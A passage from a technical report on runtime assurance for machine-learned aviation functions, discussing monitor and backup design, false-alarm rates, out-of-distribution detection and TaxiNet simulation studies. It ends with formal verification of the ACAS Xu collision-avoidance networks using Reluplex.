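- The definition of a critical failure must be right. A backup that perfectly enforces the wrong altitude limit is not perfect in the required sense.
- The simple version leaves out hardware failures, which engineers have to add separately.

Littlewood and Rushby give an aviation example of a fault outside the protected channels. In 2008, an Airbus A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because its software used a poor algorithm to remove spikes from readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow. That software had no diverse backup. An RTA system could have the same weakness if one program prepared the sensor data for both the monitor and the learned function.

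Assessors never know p_A and p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. Suppose they think the development team was equally likely to be good or poor. With a good team, p_A and p_B would be 0.0001 and 0.001, and with a poor one, 0.0019 and 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, whose product is 1 in 100,000. But the average of the two products is 1.8 in 100,000, because the high values occur together. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under assumptions they consider plausible, estimates of three parameters are enough to calculate a cautious bound that allows for this dependence.

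### Needless switching

A second channel makes the system less likely to fail to act but more likely to act needlessly. The bound above does not cover needless action, so designers need to analyse it separately.

Suppose the altitude monitor runs ten checks a second, or 36,000 an hour, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The aircraft will pull up needlessly about once every 28 hours. If one needless pull-up in 1,000 creates a hazardous situation, perhaps because another aircraft is just above, hazardous situations will occur at a rate of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 360 times the limit for a hazardous failure condition. To meet the limit, the monitor would have to give false alarms on no more than about three checks in a billion.

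Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most random false alarms and add only 0.2 seconds to the delay, or four metres of descent at 20 metres per second. As with the sign detector's twelve images, repetition would not help with persistent errors, such as a false alarm caused by a mistake in the terrain map.

### Whether the monitor's model is right

The FAA's roadmap lists three questions that researchers must answer about RTA, including whether designers have built the monitor's model correctly. Every monitor contains a model, even if it is only the formula for height lost in a pull-up. If ice on the wings reduced the acceleration in the example from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the aircraft would lose 67 metres of height in the pull-up instead of 40. An aircraft that switched at 220 metres would descend to 123 metres, 27 metres below the limit, even though the monitor had worked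 as designed.

The roadmap included a plan to evaluate monitoring with a digital twin by the end of 2025. A digital twin is a simulated copy of a system that receives the same inputs as the real one. It could represent more of the aircraft than a single formula can, but designers would have to show that this larger model is right too.

The monitor may also lack the information to tell a safe state from a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can do in this situation. Take a command that is safe in one state and dangerous in another. Let α be the probability that the monitor allows the command in the dangerous state, and β the probability that it blocks the command in the safe one. Let δ measure how different the monitor's observations are in the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if it can always tell them apart. Then:

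α + β + δ ≥ 1

In the altitude example, continuing a steady descent at 20 metres per second is safe at 230 metres but not at 210. If the altimeter's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 metres, δ for a single reading is 0.68. A monitor that allows the dangerous descent at most 1 per cent of the time must block the safe one at least 31 per cent of the time. The best possible test on one reading blocks it about 63 per cent of the time. Averaging four independent readings reduces this to about 5 per cent. At ten readings a second, the three extra readings take 0.3 seconds, during which the aircraft descends another six metres. Averaging would not correct an altimeter set to the wrong air pressure.

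If the two states look identical, δ is 0 and no monitor can be both safe and useful. For example, an altimeter that measures only the height above the ground directly below cannot detect a ridge ahead. Designers can rule out the dangerous state by choosing routes without ridges. They can also allow only commands that would be safe with or without a ridge or, if there are none, hand control to the backup.

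Wan and colleagues also warn against testing commands one at a time. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of dangerous commands, and a learned planner keeps proposing new ones until one passes. If every proposal is dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that the test accepts one is 40 per cent within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92 per cent within fifty. The monitor should instead first compute the full set of commands that would be safe in every state consistent with its readings. It can then accept any command in that set, however the planner found it.

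The chance of a safety violation is then at most the chance that the true state lies outside the monitor's estimate, plus any risk remaining in the design-time proof. The estimate has to be right about all its quantities at once. If it contains 13 independent quantities, each with a 95 per cent chance of being within its stated range, all 13 will be within range only about half the time. The monitor must also run the check even when the learned function reports high confidence, since otherwise nothing would limit a function that is confident but wrong.

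Under this theory, developers could retrain or replace the learned function without a new safety argument, as long as the monitor and backup stayed the same. Current aviation practice is stricter. Fenn and colleagues describe conditions that still require level C assurance for the learned function behind a level A wrapper, so a new version would have to be assured again. The theory comes from general control research and has not been shown to work on an aircraft.

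Even with the right model, programmers can make mistakes when they turn it into code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for such mistakes. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental vehicles in a specialised language called Copilot, which automatically converts them into C code. The tool tries to prove that, given the same inputs, the Copilot specification and the C program trigger the same responses at every step. It does this by showing that the two start in matching states and that each step keeps them matched.

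The tool found several errors in Copilot itself, including unsafe use of memory. In one case, the C code for a function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero instead of 0. A monitor that used the function to tell climbing from descending could have treated level flight as a climb or a descent. Scott and colleagues also verified a program that detects when an uncrewed aircraft comes too close to another, as well as monitors flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. The Langley monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

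The proof does not show that rounding errors are harmless, because it treats operations on decimal numbers as symbols and checks only that both versions apply the same ones in the same order. It also relies on the compiler to turn C into machine code correctly, and it covers the program only as it stands before the compiler optimises it. Most importantly, it takes the specification as given. If the designers had specified a switching altitude of 220 metres when the aircraft needed 244, the proof would still succeed.

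### Why the backup does not fly all the time

The FAA also asks why designers don't use the backup all the time if it can guarantee safe performance. Usually, the backup is safe because it does less. For example, a pull-up keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground but doesn't take it to its destination. Fenn and colleagues call such a backup a "limp home" capability.

If the backup can do the whole job just as well, the reason for using the learned function must be something other than better performance. The ACAS Xu design mentioned earlier uses networks because they need much less memory and power than the full table, which may be a good reason but has little to do with safety.

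A cautious monitor can also leave the backup in control so often that the learned function is of little use. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this with a simulated self-driving car. They made its learned software ignore a stationary obstacle, while a conventional monitor searched for obstacles with lidar, a laser scanner. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and always stopped in time with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the monitor still made the car brake, and the car completed only one run in ten.

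The researchers then let the monitor use the learned software's lane detection to find out which lane the obstacle was in. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car now usually released the throttle instead of braking. It completed seven runs in ten, still without a collision.

Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that a monitor may use such an output if it comes from a function that neither sends data to the monitored function nor receives data from it. They exclude functions that send it data because a single error in one of them could cause errors in both the monitored function and its monitor. In Daedalean's landing system, for example, one network finds the runway in the whole image and passes a cropped image to the runway extractor, so a monitor for the extractor could not use that network's output under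 this rule.

The rule is less protective if two learned functions fail together. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose also that the lane error alone causes an accident 10 per cent of the time, the obstacle error causes one 50 per cent of the time if unmonitored, and the lane error misleads the monitor half the time. In Bansal and colleagues' model, the chance of an accident is 55 per cent without a monitor, 32.5 per cent with a monitor that uses lane detection, and 10 per cent with one that ignores it.

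The guarantee excludes such double failures and assumes that lane detection is correct, since a car needs it to drive safely anyway. However, the car's lane and obstacle detection came from the same learned driving model and used the same sensors. Even if neither output feeds into the other, bad light or a gap in the training data could affect both.

Another way to avoid needless stops is to tell the learned planner which limit it violated and let it try again before the backup takes over. In a separate simulation, Bansal and colleagues found that this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Repeated attempts are safe only if the monitor never approves a dangerous action, as the researchers assume. If the monitor used a statistical test, the car would face the problem of repeated proposals that Wan and colleagues describe.

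### How much confidence the backup deserves

The FAA's remaining question is how much confidence is needed to accept that the backup is safe. The answer depends partly on how often the aircraft uses it. Suppose the monitor hands over to the backup on one approach in 50, rightly or wrongly, and a failed recovery is catastrophic. At one approach per flight hour, the backup may fail on only one handover in 20 million. Testers would need 60 million independent handovers without a failure to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. If the monitor handed over on one approach in 50,000, the backup could fail on one handover in 20,000, and 60,000 trials without a failure would be enough. A poor learned function or an overcautious monitor therefore makes the backup harder to approve.

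These trials would have to start from the states in which handovers happen. A pull-up that works from level flight may fail if the learned function has left the aircraft slow and steeply banked. Records of routine flights would contain few such states, so testers would have to create them, mostly in simulation.

For the strictest targets, most of the confidence has to come from analysis. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a formal specification of the critical properties, strong evidence that the specification is right, a proof that the software meets it, and failure-free testing. A tool like the one for Copilot can supply part of the proof. This evidence is easier to assemble for a simple backup, which is a good reason to leave out features that are not essential to recovery.

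Assessors may also be reluctant to claim that any backup is perfect. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel method to a "quasi-perfect" backup, which might fail but only extremely rarely. This claim is more realistic, but assessors still need evidence of how rare the failures are.

A backup can be simple only if the aircraft can reach safety without the information the learned function was supposed to provide. A landing system can often abandon the approach and climb away without finding the runway, though it needs terrain data, engine power and enough fuel for another attempt. A traffic detector has no equivalent maneuver, because any turn or climb might bring the aircraft closer to traffic the detector missed. Its backup would need another way to find that traffic, including aircraft without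 compatible collision-avoidance equipment.

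## TaxiNet: monitoring a network that guides a taxiing aircraft

Unlike an aircraft in flight, a taxiing aircraft can stop as a backup. This makes taxiing a convenient test for runtime assurance, and several research groups have used the same network, TaxiNet, for it. Boeing developed TaxiNet as an experimental system for DARPA's Assured Autonomy research programme and did not intend it for service.

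### The network and its controller

A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward and films the runway. From each image, TaxiNet estimates the *cross-track error*, the aircraft's distance left or right of the centreline, and the *heading error*, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version with 24 layers. Five are convolutional, meaning they search for the same small patterns all over the image.

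A conventional program steers the aircraft using the two estimates. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, give the formula for a simulated Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second:

u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

Here u is the rate of turn, p̂ the estimated cross-track error in metres and θ̂ the estimated heading error in degrees. The aircraft turns back towards the line because of the minus signs.

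The controller has no other information about where the aircraft is, so a constant error in the network's estimates causes a constant error in the aircraft's position. If TaxiNet always places the aircraft two metres too far right, the aircraft settles two metres left of the centreline, where the network's estimate is zero. A constant heading error also moves the aircraft sideways, because the two terms in the formula cancel when the aircraft is 0.44/0.74, or about 0.6 metres, off the line for each degree of error. Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and a heading error of about 2.5 degrees is enough to move the aircraft that far.

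### What the simulations found

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator. Boeing did not at first tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they had to find gaps in the training data from the network's behaviour. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments. The figures below come from the repeated experiments.

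For each run, a program chose the time of day (from 6 am to 6 pm), the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. Because many runs began outside the 1.5-metre limit, the researchers relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

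In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The researchers then repeated the failed runs, giving the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the errors came from the network, not the controller.

For each run, the simulator also recorded the margin by which the aircraft met or missed the requirement. Plotting this margin against each condition showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where another runway crosses and hides the centreline and edge markings. Its poor performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the images were bright and TaxiNet worked very well at noon.

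Comparing images from different times suggested that the aircraft's own shadow caused the afternoon fluctuations. The shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make it much fainter. Fremont and colleagues repeated the clear-weather runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared. This is better evidence than the plots alone, because only the shadow changed between the two sets of runs.

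To test whether the training data were at fault, they retrained the network on new images, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random selection from all the conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Selection spread more evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
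| Extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. Only the images had changed, so the original ones were probably the cause. The problem at the intersection was harder to fix. With extra images of it, the aircraft rarely left the runway there, but it still strayed several metres from the centreline and did worse than before on the rest of the runway.

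Adding images to fix a known weakness can also make a network worse. The researchers trained the second network in the table further, with 20 per cent more data. When the extra images came from all conditions, the success rate rose from 82 to 85 per cent. When they all showed the intersection, it fell to 73 per cent. Developers who repair a network in this way have to repeat every earlier test, because the repair can harm performance in other situations.

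### What a search before flight can miss

The simulations exposed improper learning before anyone risked an aircraft, which is a strong argument for testing the whole system this way. They could do so because the simulator provides the aircraft's true position. A test set with the same labeling errors as the training set would not have revealed some of these faults.

However, a search covers only the conditions that someone decides to vary. Fremont and colleagues at first included a single tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because its effect seemed negligible. A year later, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) found in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* a problem that the single mark had not revealed. An aircraft guided by TaxiNet often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet (305 metres) along it, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline.

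Chakraborty and colleagues instead searched by calculating a *backward reachable tube*, the set of starting states from which the controller will take the aircraft off the runway within a given time, here ten seconds. They used the simulator to find the controller's response in about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud, and trained a second neural network to approximate the boundary of the set. This took about 15 hours, whereas simulating a run from every combination would have taken about 70 days. The approximate boundary could be wrong in places.

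From some positions the aircraft left the runway on a clear morning but taxied correctly at night. In the morning, TaxiNet misidentified a stripe at the side of the runway as the centreline and steered towards it. At night the stripe was too dark to cause this error. From other positions the aircraft taxied correctly in the morning but left the runway at night, because the network could no longer detect the centreline in the dark.

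The evening shadow made little difference in this study, unlike in the earlier one. The two groups probably tested networks that were trained differently. If so, each list of failures applies only to one set of weights, and a developer who retrains TaxiNet needs a new list.

### The monitors and what they do

Another part of the Assured Autonomy programme accepted that the network might be wrong and built a runtime assurance system around it. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the team came from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

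| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time to estimate the cross-track error | Preferred source |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is unavailable or its error is larger; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration over time, starting from the best GPS or vision estimate | When the other two are unavailable |
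| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | Allows the aircraft to recover after a temporary intervention |

The first three monitors estimate the aircraft's position without using the network. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a program called the contingency manager decides whether the aircraft may continue normally, must slow down or must halt. The decision depends on both the current cross-track error and the error predicted for the point where the aircraft would stop. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager automatically from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs satisfy them.

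An example with invented numbers shows why the predicted stopping point matters. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. The monitor estimates that it is 7 metres to the right, give or take 1 metre, and it is moving at 5 metres per second, heading 5 degrees away from the line. With a one-second delay and braking at 1 metre per second squared, it travels 17.5 metres before stopping and drifts 1.5 metres further from the line. In the worst case it stops 9.5 metres from the centreline, so it has to brake almost at once. At half the speed, it stops in 5.6 metres and drifts half a metre.

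Slowing down therefore gains about a metre of room in this example. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's uncertainty to fall, which can avoid a full stop. Cofer treats avoiding stops as important because an aircraft that keeps stopping on a runway is itself a problem.

The team deliberately trained two networks badly. One learned only from morning images and had to guide the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and the other learned only from afternoon images and had to guide it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, missed departures or needless stops. The demonstration shows that the system can keep the aircraft safe despite a defect its designers planted, but not how often it would do so with a defect they had not foreseen.

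### How a detector recognises an unfamiliar image

The confidence monitor is an out-of-distribution detector. Such detectors differ in how they measure unfamiliarity. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, measure how strongly the output for a new image depends on aspects of the weights that the training images left undetermined. Their method can be added to a finished network and works as follows:

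1. Developers run the training images through the network. For each image they calculate the gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly.
2. They combine the gradients into a matrix and extract its main directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each with a strength λ₁, λ₂ and so on. These are the combinations of weights that most affect the outputs on training images. The full matrix would be too large to store, so the method compresses it with random projections.
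3. In operation, the computer calculates the gradient g for the new image and removes the part that lies along the stored directions. The size of the remainder is the score.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

For a network with one output, the score is:

score = ε² (‖g‖² − Σⱼ [λⱼ / (λⱼ + 1/(2Mε²))] (uⱼ · g)²)

M is the number of training images, and ε sets the assumed spread of the weights before training. Sharma and colleagues used ε = 1.

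For example, a toy network might have two weights and output w₁a + w₂b, where a is the strength of the white line in the image and b the strength of a shadow. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (a, b). If every training image has a = 1 and no shadow, the only stored direction is (1, 0), and training has not constrained w₂. A new image with a slightly brighter line, (1.2, 0), scores almost zero. An image with a shadow, (1, 1), scores about 1, because the shadow part of its gradient lies outside the stored direction.

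The researchers tested the method on a TaxiNet trained with 50,000 images from clear mornings, using images from other times of day and other weather as the unfamiliar ones. Across six tasks including this one, it consistently gave the most informative score of the methods that can be added to a finished network. It often matched an ensemble of five networks, which developers have to train from scratch.

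They judged the scores by a measure that needs no threshold, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. An aircraft does need a threshold, and choosing it means trading missed alarms against false ones. Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the averages are two standard deviations apart. An unfamiliar image then scores higher than a familiar one 92 per cent of the time, which sounds good. If the detector checks one image a second during ten minutes of taxiing in familiar conditions, the possible thresholds give:

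| False alarms per image | False alarms in ten minutes | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 24% |
| 5% | 30 | 36% |
| 1% | 6 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 86% |

If each alarm stopped the aircraft, only the last row would be tolerable, but in that row the detector misses most of what it should detect. This may be one reason to give the confidence monitor a secondary role, as Cofer's design does.

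### When a wrong rule looks familiar

More fundamentally, these detectors compare an image with the training data, so they cannot flag a wrong rule that the network learned from those same data. If the labelling program had placed the centreline two metres to one side in every training image, the images seen during taxiing would still resemble the training images. The detector would have no basis for raising an alarm while the aircraft taxied two metres off the line.

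In the toy network, the gradient is (a, b) whatever the labels, so the score is the same whether they were correct or wrong. In a real network, the labels influence the weights and so have some effect on the gradients. But the method of Sharma and colleagues never compares an output with the truth, so its score doesn't measure whether the learned rule is right.

The mistaken side stripe may be a real example. A detector built for a network trained on clear mornings would treat night images as unusual. It would therefore tend to raise an alarm at night, when the aircraft taxied correctly from a position far to one side, but not in the morning, when the aircraft left the runway from the same position. It might still catch the morning failure if the training data contained few images taken that far to one side.

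Unfamiliar images can also be harmless. Chakraborty and colleagues found that overcast skies barely changed TaxiNet's failures, because a filter blurs each image before it reaches the network and removes most of the difference in colour. Raising an alarm whenever the sky is cloudy would therefore stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

Ensembles have a related weakness, because networks that learned the same wrong rule will not disagree. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) reports that ensemble disagreement did not accurately predict when TaxiNet would take the aircraft off the runway. Even the network's true error predicted this poorly, because some small errors accumulated until the aircraft left the runway, while some larger ones did no harm.

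The objection therefore applies to detectors that only compare inputs with training data, but not to every learned monitor, since developers can instead train one on the system's failures.

Torfah and colleagues did this with 500 simulated runs. Their monitor was a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the conditions, and it predicted whether the aircraft would soon stray more than 2.5 metres from the centreline. It did not use the camera images or the network's output, because a fault in either could have made its predictions wrong too. The first version used the time, the weather and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which agrees with what Fremont and colleagues had found about shadows.

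That monitor missed the departures at the skid marks because none of its inputs described them. A second version also received information about skid marks. After ten time steps on a marked stretch, it switched control to a program that imitated a human driver, then returned control to TaxiNet once the aircraft had passed the marks. A simulator can supply this information directly. A real aircraft would need a map of the skid marks, which change with every landing, or a program to find them in camera images.

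Chakraborty and colleagues kept the camera as the input. They labelled each image by whether the aircraft would go on to leave the runway, then trained a classifier to recognise the dangerous ones. They set its threshold using *conformal prediction*, which relies on examples held out of training. Suppose developers have 999 held-out dangerous images and want to miss at most 5 per cent of dangerous images. They rank the 999 by how dangerous the classifier rates them and set the threshold at the rating of the 950th from the top. A new dangerous image drawn from the same conditions then has at least a 95 per cent chance of being rated at or above the threshold.

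This guarantee is useful because it applies specifically to dangerous images and holds however good or bad the classifier is. A bad classifier needs a lower threshold and gives more false alarms, which the guarantee does not limit. The guarantee also depends on the new images coming from the same conditions as the 999, so if the simulator has no skid marks, the 95 per cent does not cover images with skid marks.

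### An independent measurement and its cost

Measuring the aircraft's position without the network, for example with GPS, answers the objection more completely. If GPS places the aircraft 5 metres from the centreline, the monitor can detect the deviation whether it was caused by bad labels, a shadow or something nobody has thought of. The check also doesn't raise an alarm for network errors that don't move the aircraft anywhere dangerous.

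The other measurement may be good enough for monitoring TaxiNet but not for steering the aircraft all the time, for two reasons. First, the check can be less accurate than the guidance. TaxiNet has to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but Chakraborty and colleagues count a departure only at 10 metres on the runway they describe. A measurement accurate to 3 metres is therefore too coarse for steering but good enough for monitoring, as long as the aircraft slows down early. Second, the measurement may be available only some of the time, which is tolerable in a monitor if the aircraft can stop when the measurement is unavailable.

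The GPS and inertial monitors need regular corrections to maintain even this coarser accuracy. Daedalean assumed that the GPS positions in its flight tests were accurate to about 10 metres, which would not distinguish the centreline from the edge of this runway. Cofer's GPS monitor instead adds up velocities, which gives a smooth estimate but lets small errors accumulate. A constant velocity error of 5 centimetres per second becomes 3 metres after a minute. The inertial monitor drifts faster because it adds up accelerations to get velocity, then adds up velocities to get position. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

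The monitors are less independent because the corrections come from the computer-vision monitor. That monitor contains no learned network, but it also looks for a painted line. A conventional edge detector could mistake the side stripe for the centreline, as TaxiNet did, or lose the line at an intersection or under skid marks. The error would then pass to the GPS monitor at the next reset, and could also enter the inertial monitor's starting value. Designers could reduce this risk by accepting a correction only if drift could explain its size, or by surveying the runway and using more accurate satellite navigation. The second option adds equipment on the ground or in the aircraft.

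The monitors need assurance as well. Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a GPS estimate and a command to stop, but it is harder for a vision program that has to find the centreline in every kind of light.

Stopping is a good backup only if the aircraft can safely stay where it stops. The fallback in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* slows the aircraft at every alarm and stops it if the alarms continue. This causes a delay on a quiet taxiway, but on an active runway it could put the aircraft in another aircraft's path.

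### Recent work and detection rates

Recent research tends to combine several kinds of monitor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surrounding conditions, the flow of data, the model's own operation (such as its response time) and its outputs. It also distinguishes sudden changes from slow ones. A failed light is obvious in a single image, but gradually fading runway paint may not be. If fading raised the monitor's average score by a fifth of a standard deviation, no single image would stand out, but in an average over 1,000 independent images, the change would be about six times the random variation.

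In 2026, Dario and colleagues set out to unify approaches to runtime monitoring for landing. The methods they cite include detectors that measure the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours among the training images, and conformal prediction applied to runway detection. A nearest-neighbour detector has the same weakness as the gradient method, because a mislabelled training image still counts as a close neighbour.

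The TaxiNet studies do not give a detection rate that an engineer could use in a safety assessment. Sharma and colleagues compare how well methods rank images, and Cofer describes his test results in words. Torfah and colleagues report that weighting the training to tolerate more false alarms left fewer dangerous situations undetected, but they do not quantify the trade-off. The designer chooses the rate in Chakraborty and colleagues' guarantee, and the guarantee applies to simulated images like those used to set the threshold. Daedalean's flights in Florida did not measure a rate either, because the company had switched off its monitor.

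The rate that TaxiNet would need is easier to estimate. The best retrained network left the runway in 0.5 per cent of 30-second runs, although many of these runs started far from the centreline and so were harder than ordinary taxiing. If designers wanted at most one uncontained departure in 100,000 such runs, the monitor and the stop together could fail in no more than one departure out of 500. By the rule of three, supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take 1,500 independent departures, all of them contained. At 0.5 per cent, collecting that many takes about 300,000 runs, or 2,500 hours of simulated taxiing. A group of computers could do this, but the result would hold only for the conditions that the simulation varied and for sensor errors that it reproduced realistically.

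## ACAS Xu: a collision-avoidance network checked against its table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that its designers specified as a large table of scores. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Engineers can compare such a network with the right answer for every entry in the table, which is rare for a learned function. No such list of answers exists for every image that TaxiNet's camera might take. The ACAS Xu networks are research prototypes, and *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) still describes the specified system as a huge table.

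### From a table to a network

ACAS Xu helps one aircraft, called the ownship, avoid colliding with another, called the intruder. The table has seven inputs: the distance between the two aircraft, the direction from the ownship to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Every second, the system chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

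Designers calculate the scores by dynamic programming. They assign a high penalty to a collision and a low one to an unnecessary alert, and they model how the two aircraft are likely to move. A program then works backwards from the end of an encounter, adding up the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation. In flight, the computer finds the nearest entry in the table and picks the advisory with the best score. The tables come from this calculation and not from labelled examples, although the FAA describes ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, as using risk models developed through machine learning.

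The table in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) covers 120 million situations, with five scores for each. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the table's designers thinned it out from hundreds of gigabytes. Pagetti (2023) gives a size of 4 gigabytes. A modern computer can easily store that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that a version smaller than 120 megabytes would run on existing equipment.

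The 2016 network has about 600,000 weights and needs 2.4 megabytes, a thousandth of the table's size. Researchers later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to vertical conflict. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 nodes, and all 45 together need less than 3 megabytes.

The ACAS Xu network is meant to memorise its training examples, because the table contains every situation the designers specified and researchers can train and test on all of it. In a runway detector, memorisation would be a fault. With ordinary training, a small error could reverse the order of the best two advisories, which often have nearly equal scores. Julian and colleagues therefore used a loss function that penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or the others look better. This raised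 the network's agreement with the table on turns from 72–74 per cent to 90–94 per cent.

Over the whole table, the network's preferred advisory differed from the table's in 2.07 per cent of situations, or about 2.5 million entries. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, however, the probability of a near mid-air collision was slightly lower with the network (1.27 × 10⁻⁴) than with the table (1.55 × 10⁻⁴). In one encounter, the network's advisory to turn came slightly earlier and prevented a collision that occurred with the table. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smooth output, since the table's advice jumps from one entry to the next. A disagreement with the table is therefore not always a mistake, but the encounters were mostly near misses and do not show how the network would perform in ordinary traffic.

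Comparing the network with every table entry also leaves the inputs between the table's points unchecked. The network can receive any of these inputs in flight, and its output there could differ from its output at the points on either side.

### How a solver reaches a proof

Formal verification can cover these gaps by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that does this for networks whose nodes use the ReLU function. A ReLU node outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is always either active or inactive. Once the state of every node is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether they have a solution within given limits.

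The solver tries to break the property:

1. The engineer specifies a range of inputs and an output that would violate the property.
2. The solver calculates the highest and lowest value each node can reach in that range. This settles the state of some nodes.
3. It searches for an input that produces the forbidden output.
4. If it cannot resolve the search directly, it picks an unsettled node and examines the active and inactive cases separately.
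5. If it finds such an input, the property is false and the engineer has an example. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds for the whole range.

Katz and colleagues use a toy network with one input x and two ReLU nodes, which outputs max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each node can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The solver then splits on the sign of x. If x is positive or zero, the second node outputs 0 and the total is x. If x is negative, the first node outputs 0 and the total is −x. The total is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

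One split was enough here, but a network with 300 nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive nodes. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by delaying splits. It starts with values that violate some of the equations or ReLU conditions and repairs the violations one at a time, splitting a node only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the nodes was often enough for the limits to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

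### Ten properties of single networks

Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to the 45 prototype networks, each of which has 300 ReLU nodes. Earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The researchers tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 |
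| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
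| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| Three other tests of consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | Proved |

Proof times varied widely, from about five minutes per network for one of the properties about an intruder directly ahead to a total of 110 hours for the 41 proofs in the first row.

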